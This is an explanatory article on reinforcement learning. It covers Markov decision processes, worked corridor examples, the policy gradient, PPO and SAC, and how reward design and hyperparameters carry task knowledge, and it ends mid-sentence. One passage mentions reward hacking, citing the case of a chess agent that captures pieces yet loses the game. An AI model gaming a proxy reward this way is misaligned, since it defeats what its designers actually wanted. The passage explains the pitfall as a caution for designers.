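# Whether one reinforcement learning algorithm can solve diverse tasks, and the role of reward specification

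## What a reinforcement learning algorithm is given

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves its behaviour by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to choose actions that bring more reward. The agent is not given correct answers, unlike a model in supervised learning, which trains on labelled examples. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to board games, robots and language models, often with the same algorithm. The two best-known algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and SAC (soft actor-critic), do not contain the rules of chess or the physics of walking.

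One reinforcement learning algorithm can be applied to different tasks because it interacts with each through the same narrow interface. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook (2018), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto propose that three signals are enough to describe any problem of learning to reach a goal: the actions the agent chooses, the states on which it bases the choice, and the rewards that define the goal. They allow that the scheme may not suit every problem, but it applies widely. For a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that makes a useful chemical, the states might be temperature readings and a list of ingredients, the actions target temperatures and stirring rates, and the reward the rate at which the chemical is produced. For a robot arm that moves parts, the states might be joint angles and velocities, the actions motor voltages, and the reward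 +1 for each part put in place. In both cases the reward is a single number, and an algorithm written for the interface can run on either task.

### The Markov decision process

The mathematical form of this interface is the Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- a set of states $s$;
- a set of actions $a$;
- the environment dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$;
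- the reward function $R(s,a,s')$, the number the agent receives for that step;
- the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The state therefore has to include anything from the past that matters for the future.

Sutton and Barto use "dynamics" differently, for a single function, $p(s',r \mid s,a)$, which gives the probability of the next state and the reward together. Summing it over the possible rewards yields $P$, and averaging the reward for each transition yields $R$. Separating the function into $P$ and $R$ loses only the random variation of rewards around their average, which does not affect how much reward the agent can expect.

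Sutton and Barto separate transition probabilities from rewards in their example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low, and the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge. Searching on a low battery risks running flat and needing a rescue, which gives a reward of −3. Their table for the robot lists the transition probabilities in one column and the rewards in another, and nothing in the definition ties the two columns together. Changing the −3 to −30 would alter one reward entry and leave every probability the same. A better battery would change the probabilities, but the robot would still receive +1 for a can and −3 for a rescue.

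The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. In current systems a neural network usually computes it. What a policy earns from time $t$ onwards is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots$$

With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. Since both the environment and the policy may involve chance, the useful quantity is the expected return. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return when the agent starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The related function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent starts in state $s$, takes action $a$, and then follows $\pi$.

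Values at neighbouring states have to agree with each other, and the Bellman equation expresses that agreement:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\bigr]$$

In words, the value of a state is the reward the agent can expect on the next step plus the discounted value of wherever it lands, averaged over the actions it may choose and the states that may follow. For the best possible policy, a maximum over actions takes the place of the average over actions:

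$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\bigr]$$

*Improving the performance of Learned Controllers in Behavior Trees* (2023), a paper on combining learned skills, writes the equation this way, with the dynamics and the reward as separate factors. Changing either factor alone still leaves a well-formed problem with a best policy.

### One corridor, two rewards

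For example, suppose an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. It starts in cell 3 and can step left or right. Each run, or episode, ends when it enters cell 1 or cell 5. The reward is +1 for entering cell 5 and 0 for every other step, and the discount factor is 0.9.

We can compute the values by working backwards from the end. From cell 4, a step to the right earns 1 and ends the episode, so cell 4 is worth 1. From cell 3, a step to the right earns nothing and leads to cell 4, so cell 3 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. From cell 2, a step to the right leads to cell 3, while a step to the left ends the episode with nothing, so cell 2 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The best policy is to step right in every cell. If the agent instead tossed a fair coin to choose each step, the Bellman equations for that policy show that cell 3 would be worth only about 0.38.

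Now move the +1 from cell 5 to cell 1.

| Reward | Value of cell 2 | Value of cell 3 | Value of cell 4 | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for entering cell 5 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | always right |
| +1 for entering cell 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | always left |

The corridor is the same, every entry of $P$ is the same, and the best policy is the exact opposite.

Changing the effects of actions can also change the values of cells or the best policy, even when the reward function stays the same. If the +1 stays at cell 5 but each step fails one time in five, leaving the agent where it was, going right is still best. However, the value of cell 3 falls to about 0.86, because delays reduce the discounted reward. If the two actions are instead swapped, so that the action labelled "right" moves the agent left, the best policy reverses.

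The discount factor also affects how much speed matters. If it were 1 instead of 0.9, cell 3 would be worth 1 whether the agent walked straight to cell 5 or first paced between cells 3 and 4 for an hour. Sutton and Barto set a similar problem as an exercise, in which a designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, applies no discount, and finds that the robot never gets any better at escaping. The designer presumably wanted a quick escape, but neither the reward nor the discount favors speed. A reward of −1 for every step spent in the maze would favor a quick escape.

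### Learning from samples

Someone who knows $P$ and $R$ can, in principle, compute the best policy without trial and error. This is called planning, and the classical technique for it is dynamic programming. In reinforcement learning, as the survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it, agents lack complete knowledge of both functions. The algorithm receives a stream of samples instead. In the corridor, one episode might be recorded as "cell 3, right, reward 0; cell 4, right, reward 1; end". This record contains the rewards and the cells visited, but not the formulas for the reward and the dynamics that produced them.

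That can be enough. The simplest method averages the returns that followed each action in each state. Each average is an estimate of $Q$, and the agent can pick the action with the highest estimate without predicting where that action leads. In a later chapter of their textbook, on such averaging methods, Sutton and Barto call it striking that the methods need no prior knowledge of the dynamics and can still reach optimal behaviour. To guarantee this, the agent has to keep trying every action, including those that look bad.

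Sampling can be easier than calculation even when the rules are known. Blackjack's rules are public, but working out the probability of every outcome for every hand is laborious and error-prone. Sutton and Barto instead simulated 500,000 games under one fixed policy and averaged the results, which gave a very good estimate of that policy's values. Larger problems have too many states to keep a separate average for each. Backgammon has about 10²⁰, so a practical algorithm has to fit a function, now usually a neural network, that generalises from the states it has visited to the rest.

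Algorithms differ in which samples they can use. An on-policy algorithm, such as PPO, learns only from data that the current policy produced. An off-policy algorithm, such as SAC, can also learn from stored data from earlier policies. If the corridor agent wanders at random at first and later settles on going right, an on-policy algorithm discards the data from the wandering, while an off-policy algorithm can keep learning from it.

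### What "one algorithm" can mean

None of the above requires a change to the algorithm when the task changes. But "one algorithm for many tasks" can mean at least three things, and people mix them up. Much depends on the settings (hyperparameters), which are numbers that a person fixes before training. Examples are the discount factor and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

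The most modest claim is that the same update rule works on many tasks once someone has tuned its settings for each. Much current research works this way. *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (2026) states that "most methods need to be tuned for each domain". Its experiments try a range of settings on two tasks from each group of related tasks, with four training runs per setting, and keep the best setting for that group. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) uses much the same procedure, but tunes for each task on one benchmark where tasks within a group differ a lot. Both papers tune the rival methods too, so the comparisons are fair. But tuning selects settings using scores from the tasks in the final evaluation, or close relatives of them, so the settings already contain implicit knowledge of those tasks when the final runs start.

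A stronger claim is that one algorithm can solve diverse tasks without changing its settings. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) tests this by comparing algorithms across a set of environments while allowing each algorithm only one group of settings. One version covers all 28 environments of the DM Control suite, a standard collection of simulated control problems. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) derives improved default settings from the best trials on other environments, but finds that searching for settings on the target environment still works better. The most important settings and their best values differ between environments, so no single default can match the best choice for every environment.

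The most ambitious reading is that one trained network can do many tasks. This is a claim about what a network has learned, and it does not follow from either of the other readings. Running the same algorithm with the same settings once on chess and once on a walking robot produces two networks, and the chess network cannot make the robot walk. *One for All* (2026) tests this kind of transfer by training a model on one robot manipulation task and applying it to five, with no further training on the new ones. The error in the model's value predictions kept falling on four of the five tasks and diverged on a button-pressing task. The falling error shows that the predictions became more accurate, but not that a robot could complete those four tasks.

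One algorithm solving diverse tasks mainly means that the same update rule can learn each of them, with its settings either tuned for each task or kept the same. Training a single network to perform all the tasks is a separate goal.

### The reward and what the designer wanted

The reward is the algorithm's only information about what the agent should achieve. The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. Training uses a proxy reward, which stands in for the true objective.

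In chess, a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end seems to match the goal of the game. But this reward is sparse, meaning that the agent receives it only rarely. According to a lecture from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025), the agent must play an entire game to get any feedback, and the algorithm may have to connect the result with a decisive move made thirty moves before the end. A dense reward, which arrives at most steps, makes that connection easier. For instance, researchers who train walking robots have rewarded them at every step in proportion to their forward motion.

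Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess agent for capturing pieces, because it might find a way to capture them even if it loses the game. Researchers call this failure reward hacking. Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, and to put hints about how to achieve it elsewhere, for example in the agent's initial policy.

This is good advice, but Sutton and Barto's own textbook describes a case where following it did not work. Reddy and colleagues (2016) trained a simulated glider to gain altitude by soaring on rising air. The obvious reward was the altitude gained by the end of each episode, with a large penalty for touching the ground, but the glider did not learn from it when episodes had a realistic length. After trying various alternatives, the team got the best learning from a proxy for altitude gain, a reward at every step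 that combined the wind's vertical speed and vertical acceleration. With this reward, learning settled within a few hundred episodes, and the glider climbed by spiralling inside the rising column of air.

The update rule in that study was generic and contained nothing about air, so the researchers supplied knowledge of the task through their other choices. They tested which sensor readings to pass to the agent and found that wind acceleration and the twisting force on the wings worked best, while temperature hardly helped. They fixed how far each action turned the wings. They also varied the discount factor, finding that altitude gain peaked at 0.99, and rewrote the reward until the glider learned.

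## How PPO and SAC learn without knowing the task

PPO and SAC both store the policy as a neural network with adjustable numbers, called parameters and written $\theta$. They learn by changing $\theta$ to increase the expected return. Neither needs a formula for the environment dynamics $P$ to do this, even though the return depends on which states the agent reaches, and those depend on $P$. PPO uses a short piece of calculus called the policy gradient, while SAC learns a $Q$ function from samples and uses it to improve the policy.

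### The policy gradient

A trajectory $\tau$ is the record of one episode: the starting state $s_0$, the action $a_0$, the next state $s_1$, and so on to the end. Its probability is a product. Each step contributes one factor from the policy and one from the environment:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here $p_0$ gives the probability of each starting state and $T$ is the number of steps. Write $G(\tau)$ for the return of the whole episode. The quantity to increase is the average return, with each trajectory weighted by its probability:

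$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,G(\tau)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta J$ lists the slope of $J$ with respect to every parameter, and a small step along it raises $J$. Only $p_\theta(\tau)$ depends on $\theta$, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_\tau \nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)\,G(\tau)$$

Sampling cannot estimate this sum as it stands, because the weights $\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau)$ are not probabilities. The remedy is an identity from the chain rule. Since the derivative of $\log x$ is $1/x$, it follows that $\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\tau) = p_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$. Substituting this brings the probabilities back and turns the sum into an expected value:

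$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\bigl[G(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\bigr]$$

A program can estimate an expected value by running the policy many times and averaging. What remains is to find $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \log p_0(s_0) + \sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t) + \sum_{t}\log P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

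Now differentiate with respect to $\theta$. Changing the parameters of a robot's policy network does not change the physics of the floor, so neither $p_0$ nor $P$ contains $\theta$, and their derivatives are zero. Only the middle sum survives:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\Bigl[G(\tau)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Bigr]$$

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the same steps and traces the resulting estimator, REINFORCE, to a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams. *Policy Gradient with Second Order Momentum* (2025) proves as a lemma that runs of the current policy are therefore enough to estimate the term $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$, without knowledge of the dynamics. The dynamics still affect the estimate through the samples, but nobody has to specify them because the environment produces next states with the right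 frequencies.

The formula for the reward drops out too, because $G(\tau)$ enters the expression as a plain number and no step of the derivation differentiates it. The reward can therefore come from a sensor, the result of a chess game or a person pressing a button. The derivation also places no limit on what the actions are. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, the actions are tokens, the word fragments a model writes, and the surviving terms are the gradients of the probabilities the model assigns to them.

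The five-cell corridor illustrates the estimator. Suppose the discount factor is 1 and the policy has a single parameter $\theta$, so that in every cell the agent steps right with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$, it is equally likely to step left or right, and the derivative of the log-probability is +0.5 for each step right and −0.5 for each step left. An episode that ends in cell 5 contains exactly two more steps right than left, whatever its length, so its derivatives add up to 1. Its return is also 1, so the product of the two is 1. An episode that ends in cell 1 has a return of 0 and contributes nothing. Half of all episodes end in cell 5, so the average product is 0.5. Because it is positive, raising $\theta$, which makes steps right more likely, raises the expected return.

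Anyone who knows the corridor's layout can check this estimate. An agent that steps right with probability $p$ reaches cell 5 before cell 1 with probability $p^2/(p^2+(1-p)^2)$. At $p = 1/2$, the derivative of this expression with respect to $\theta$ is 0.5, which matches the estimate computed from only recorded actions and rewards.

Now suppose the effects of the two actions are swapped. Episodes that end in cell 5 then contain two more "left" choices than "right" choices, their derivatives add up to −1, and the average becomes −0.5. The update now correctly favours "left", without any change to the program. The average is also −0.5 if the actions keep their original effects and the +1 moves to cell 1.

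### Advantage: better or worse than usual

The estimator is correct on average but noisy. In the corridor, a lucky episode reinforces every action in it, including the steps to the left that delayed the agent. The noise grows in long episodes because the effect of each action mixes with the effects of all the others. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its online reinforcement learning course, explains two ways to reduce the noise without changing the average.

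One is to weight each action only by the rewards that came after it, since an action cannot have caused earlier rewards. The other is to subtract a baseline, a number that depends on the state but not on the action. Subtracting it doesn't change the average gradient, because the action probabilities add to 1 and so the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ over actions sampled from the policy is zero. For the fair coin, that average is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.

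The usual baseline is the value function. Subtracting $V$ from $Q$ gives the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

A positive advantage means that the action leads to a higher return than the policy's average choice in that state. With the discount factor back at 0.9, the coin-tossing policy gives cells 2, 3 and 4 the values 0.170, 0.378 and 0.670. Stepping right from cell 3 has a value of 0.9 × 0.670 = 0.603, so its advantage is 0.603 − 0.378 = 0.225. Stepping left has an advantage of −0.225.

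In a real task nobody has these values, so the algorithm trains a second neural network to predict them from the observed returns. This value network is often called the critic, and the policy the actor. The critic's predictions can replace part of the observed return, and the question is how much to rely on them. The method that PPO uses, generalised advantage estimation, comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from the one-step surprise, the difference between what the critic predicted and what one more step revealed:

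$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The advantage estimate is a sum of these surprises, with later ones counting for less:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead the estimate uses observed rewards before relying on the critic. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the first surprise. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the observed discounted return minus $V(s_t)$.

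In the episode "right, right" from cell 3, with the correct values above, the surprises are 0.225 and 1 − 0.670 = 0.330. For the first step, $\lambda = 0$ gives an estimate of 0.225, which is the true advantage. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives 0.225 + 0.9 × 0.330 = 0.522, which is too high because the second coin toss was lucky. In other episodes the toss would be unlucky, and over many episodes the estimate would average 0.225.

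Early in training, when the critic is wrong, the comparison reverses. If the critic predicts 0 for every cell, $\lambda = 0$ gives the first step an estimate of 0, so the step gets no credit for the success that followed. With $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is 0.9, which is noisy but reflects what happened.

A low $\lambda$ therefore reduces noise but introduces bias when the critic is inaccurate. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than noise, because more data averages out noise but does not remove bias, which can lead to a poor policy. Values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 are a compromise between noise and bias. In their experiments, simulated two-legged robots learned to run after the equivalent of one to two weeks of continuous practice. The robots' networks turned joint readings directly into motor torques, without any model of the body's mechanics.

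### PPO: small steps on fresh data

The policy gradient formula averages over trajectories of the current policy, so after one gradient step the data no longer matches the policy. OpenAI warns that after this first step the quantity being optimised has no further connection to performance, and that optimising it further on the same data usually makes the policy much worse. Collecting a new batch for every gradient step would avoid the problem but waste most of the information in each batch.

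PPO gets several steps out of each batch by removing the incentive to move far from the policy that collected it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe a loop of four stages:

1. Run the current policy in several copies of the environment for a fixed number of steps.
2. Estimate the advantage of every action taken, using generalised advantage estimation cut off at the end of the recorded stretch.
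3. Make several passes over the batch in small portions, taking a gradient step on each portion.
4. Discard the batch and start again with the new policy.

The third stage depends on the probability ratio, which compares the new policy with the old one on an action that the old one took:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The ratio is 1 before the first gradient step. Multiplying it by the advantage gives an objective that rises when good actions become more likely and bad ones less likely. With no limit, the optimiser would keep pushing. PPO therefore computes a second version, in which it clips the ratio to the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$, and takes the smaller of the two:

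$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Bigl[\min\bigl(\rho_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the old policy chose an action with probability 0.5. After a few gradient steps, the probability is 0.65, so the ratio is 1.3. If the advantage was +2, the unclipped term is 1.3 × 2 = 2.6 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The minimum is 2.4, and raising the probability further doesn't change it, so the gradient from this sample is zero.

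If the advantage was −2, the action was a bad one, and the policy has moved the wrong way. The unclipped term is −2.6 and the clipped term is −2.4, so the minimum is −2.6. That term still varies with the ratio, so its gradient remains and pushes the probability back down. The same logic holds when the probability has fallen, here to 0.35:

| New probability | Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Effect of the gradient |
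|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.3 | +2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| 0.65 | 1.3 | −2 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | lowers the probability |
| 0.35 | 0.7 | +2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | raises the probability |
| 0.35 | 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |

The clip stops a sample from pushing the policy further in a direction it has already moved, but not from correcting a mistake. The ratio can still pass 1.2, either through a single large gradient step or through updates for other samples, since all states share one network.

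Schulman and colleagues tested how much the clip contributes on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the average score was 0.82. With no clip or other penalty on large changes, the average was −0.39, worse than a random policy, mainly because of a very negative score on one task. Changing the clip's width mattered less, with averages of 0.76 at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 0.70 at $\epsilon = 0.3$.

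PPO's objective contains only probabilities and advantages, so it does not depend on the kind of action. For the simulated robots, the network produced the centre of a bell curve for each motor command. For Atari games, a different network produced a probability for each joystick move. The clip and the advantage formula were the same in both cases.

### SAC: reusing old data

SAC also has a separate actor and critic, but its critic estimates $Q$ instead of $V$, and its actor learns to choose actions with a high $Q$. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced the algorithm. Later that year, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) presented a simpler version and tests on physical robots. The description below follows the later version.

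SAC also changes the objective. Besides reward, the policy earns a bonus for randomness, which entropy measures:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t r_{t+1} + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\bigr)\Bigr],\qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = -\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl[\log\pi(a\mid s)\bigr]$$

Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions and low when it nearly always picks the same one. The temperature $\alpha$ sets the weight of the entropy bonus, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0, the objective approaches the ordinary one.

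The best policy for a given $Q$ under this objective chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$. If there are only two actions, worth 1.0 and 0.8, the policy picks the better one with probability 0.55 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.1, and nearly 1 at 0.01. The agent therefore keeps trying actions that look nearly as good as the best one and rarely tries those that look clearly worse. If the estimate of 0.8 was too low, further trials will correct it.

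**The critic.** SAC stores every step in a replay buffer, a large memory of records $(s, a, r, s')$ that give the state, the action, the reward and the next state. To train the critic, it draws a random group of records and computes a target for each, the number that $Q(s,a)$ should have been:

$$y = r + \gamma(1-d)\Bigl[\min_{i=1,2}\bar Q_i(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')\Bigr],\qquad a'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s')$$

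This is the Bellman equation with the entropy bonus added, hence the name soft Bellman target. The indicator $d$ is 1 if the episode ended at that step, when no future value remains, and 0 otherwise. The exact equation averages over all possible next states, which requires knowing $P$, but the target uses only the next state that the environment produced. Over many records, those next states appear in proportion to their probabilities, just as they do in the policy gradient.

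Taking the minimum over two networks corrects for systematic overestimation. Training the actor to favour high values of $Q$ steers it towards actions whose values the critic overestimates. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook, explains that the maximum of several noisy estimates is, on average, at least as high as the true value. Suppose two actions are both worth 5 and each estimate is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The higher estimate is 6 three times out of four and 4 otherwise, which averages 5.5. Targets built on such estimates pass the error back to earlier states, where it can accumulate.

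SAC therefore trains two critics separately and uses the lower estimate. For example, suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.99, the temperature is 0.2 and the log-probability is −1.2. If the critics' estimates for the next action are 10.4 and 10.0, the target is 1 + 0.99 × (10.0 + 0.24) = 11.14. With the higher estimate, it would be 11.53. Haarnoja and colleagues report that SAC could learn to control a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions using a single critic, but that two critics made learning significantly faster, especially on harder tasks.

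The bars over $\bar Q_1$ and $\bar Q_2$ mark slowly changing copies of the critics. After each update, each copy moves 0.5% of the way towards its original. Without these copies, every change to a critic would immediately change the target it is trained to match, which can make training unstable.

**The actor.** SAC then adjusts the policy to lower

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) - \min_{i=1,2} Q_i(s,a)\Bigr],\qquad a = f_\theta(s,\xi)$$

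In the second expression, the policy network turns the state and some random noise $\xi$ into an action. With the noise fixed, a small change in $\theta$ produces a small change in the action. Because the critic is a neural network, it can be differentiated to get the slope of $Q$ with respect to that action. If turning a motor slightly harder would raise the critic's estimate, the update makes the policy turn it slightly harder. This gradient indicates which way to change the action, whereas REINFORCE can only make a sampled action more or less likely. Haarnoja and colleagues chose this gradient because it is less noisy.

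*PIPPS* (2019), a paper on learning with models of the environment, points out that differentiating through the actions of a whole trajectory requires a known or estimated model of the dynamics, because the calculation passes through every state transition. SAC differentiates through only one action and then through the critic. The critic has learned from samples what tends to follow each action, so its slope can replace the derivative of the real environment. If that slope is wrong, however, the actor moves the wrong way until new data corrects it.

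A good value for the temperature $\alpha$ depends on the scale of the rewards, and the original version of SAC was sensitive to that scale. The later version adjusts $\alpha$ during training to keep the policy's average entropy near a target. It raises $\alpha$ when the policy is too predictable and lowers it when the policy is too random.

Haarnoja and colleagues also prove that an idealised form of the algorithm, which alternates between evaluating a policy exactly and improving it, converges to the best policy in the chosen family. The proof assumes a finite set of actions and a table of exact values. Neither assumption holds for the practical algorithm, so the evidence that it works comes from experiments.

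### What the designer supplies

The PPO and SAC update rules don't mention a particular task, but both algorithms need some information about the task. OpenAI's chapter includes a 128-line example program that implements the basic policy gradient. The program sets up its policy network for a task using two numbers, the length of the observation and the number of available actions. It then receives observations, rewards, and a signal for whether the episode is over. PPO and SAC use the same interface.

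| | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplied to the algorithm** | | |
| Action type | discrete or continuous | continuous, with a range for each action |
| Observation shape | length of the list, or image size | length of the list, or image size |
| Reward signal | one number per step | one number per step |
| Episode ends | a yes-or-no signal | a yes-or-no signal |
| **Absent from the algorithm** | | |
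| Equations of motion | absent; samples replace them | absent; the critic learns their consequences |
| Formula for the reward | absent | absent |
| Meaning of a state | absent; a list of numbers | absent; a list of numbers |

If an engineer shuffled the order of a robot's joint readings once, before training, an ordinary fully connected network would learn just as well, because nothing in it marks one number as a knee and another as an ankle. Image networks are a partial exception. They are designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, which is knowledge about images, though not about any one task.

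A robot-hand experiment by Haarnoja and colleagues shows that an algorithm can learn a task without access to the formula that computes its reward. A three-fingered hand had to turn a valve until a coloured mark pointed right. A motor attached to the valve measured its angle, and the team computed the reward from that measurement. The policy received camera images and the positions and velocities of the finger joints, but not the valve angle. It had to learn from the rewards that the angle mattered, and learn to read it from the images. Training took about 20 hours, compared with 3 hours for the same algorithm when the policy received the angle directly.

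PPO and SAC start training without knowing the task, but by the end their networks have learned a great deal about it. For example, the critic trained on the valve task has learned how finger movements affect the valve, though only as expected returns for one particular reward.

### Data, stability and typical uses

PPO and SAC differ most in how long they keep their data. PPO discards each batch after a handful of passes. With the published settings, SAC keeps a buffer of a million records and draws 256 of them for every new step. Once the buffer is full, each record contributes to about 256 updates on average before a newer one replaces it.

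SAC can reuse old records because each record $(s,a,r,s')$ is evidence about the dynamics and the reward function, which don't change when the policy does. In the critic's target, only the next action $a'$ depends on the policy, and SAC samples it from the current policy at each update. PPO's advantages, by contrast, estimate how good an action was compared with the average choice of the policy that collected the data, so they go out of date as the policy improves. Reusing old records is safe only while the environment stays the same. If someone changes a robot's motors or rewrites its reward, SAC trains its critic on outdated data.

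Reusing data matters most when each step is slow or risky to collect. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a small four-legged robot to walk in about two hours of real time, or 160,000 steps, with no simulator. An untrained robot falls often, and too many falls damage it, so a method that needed ten times as many steps might never have finished. A fast simulator can run thousands of copies at once, so new data is quick to collect and it is reasonable to discard it after use in exchange for a simpler algorithm.

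PPO is stable because it uses fresh data and limits its updates. Its critic only helps to reduce noise, so with a high $\lambda$ a poor critic slows learning without necessarily misdirecting it. SAC relies far more on its critic, which learns from its own predictions and from data collected by older policies. This combination tends to make training unstable, and the slow copies, the paired critics and the entropy bonus all help to stabilize it. Haarnoja and colleagues compared SAC on a humanoid task with a variant that had a deterministic policy and no entropy bonus. Results were similar across five runs of SAC but differed widely across five runs of the variant.

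It is harder to say which algorithm is more stable overall. The SAC papers report that SAC learned faster than PPO on the harder simulated tasks, and attribute the difference to the large batches PPO needs there. But SAC's inventors ran those comparisons, with five runs per algorithm, and PPO's inventors ran the tests that favoured PPO a year earlier.

The type of action often determines the choice between PPO and SAC before stability is considered. Standard SAC is for continuous actions, such as motor torques, because its actor update uses the slope of $Q$ with respect to the action. Discrete actions, such as "left" and "right" on a joystick, have no such slope because they can't be changed slightly. A discrete version of SAC has to replace that update, for instance by averaging the critic's estimates over all the actions, weighted by their probabilities.

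With few discrete actions, a separate actor is unnecessary because a program can compare the values of all the actions and choose the highest. *Chapter 3 Policy Gradient Methods*, a set of Harvard course notes, explains that with continuous actions, finding the action with the highest $Q$ is itself an optimisation problem that takes a lot of computation. Even six motors with only ten settings each give a million combinations to compare at every step. SAC's actor avoids this search by learning to produce a good action directly.

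PPO needs only the probability of the action it took, so it works whether the actions are motor commands, joystick movements or tokens. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) calls it one of the most popular on-policy algorithms. People tend to use PPO where they can generate a lot of data, as in simulated robotics, video games and language-model training. They tend to use SAC for continuous control where data is scarce, especially on physical robots.

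## Task knowledge that remains in the settings

PPO and SAC will run on any task that supplies observations, rewards and an end-of-episode signal. Whether they learn anything depends partly on numerical settings a person chose with some kind of task in mind. The effect is easiest to show with the size of the rewards.

### The size of the rewards

Doubling every reward in a Markov decision process doubles every value and leaves the best policy unchanged. SAC's objective lacks this property, because the reward competes with the entropy bonus. If someone multiplies every reward by ten, each step contributes

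$$10\,r + \alpha\mathcal{H} = 10\left[\,r + \tfrac{\alpha}{10}\,\mathcal{H}\right]$$

The factor in front of the bracket has no influence on which policy is best. Multiplying the rewards by ten is therefore the same as dividing the temperature by ten. Consider a single choice between two actions worth 1 and 0, at a temperature of 1:

| Rewards multiplied by | Values of the two actions | Probability of choosing the better one |
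|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 and 0 | about 52% |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 73% |
| 10 | 10 and 0 | over 99.99% |

An engineer who rewarded a robot for distance and changed the unit from metres to decimetres would move from the second row to the third, perhaps without noticing.

In the first SAC paper, Haarnoja and colleagues called reward scale "the only hyperparameter that requires tuning". They multiplied the rewards by 5 for four simulated robots, by 10 for one humanoid and by 20 for another. The policy stayed almost uniformly random when the rewards were too small. When they were too large, the agent learned quickly at first, but then nearly stopped exploring and ended up with mediocre behaviour.

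The automatic temperature in the later version removes this setting. Haarnoja and colleagues adjust $\alpha$ by gradient steps that lower

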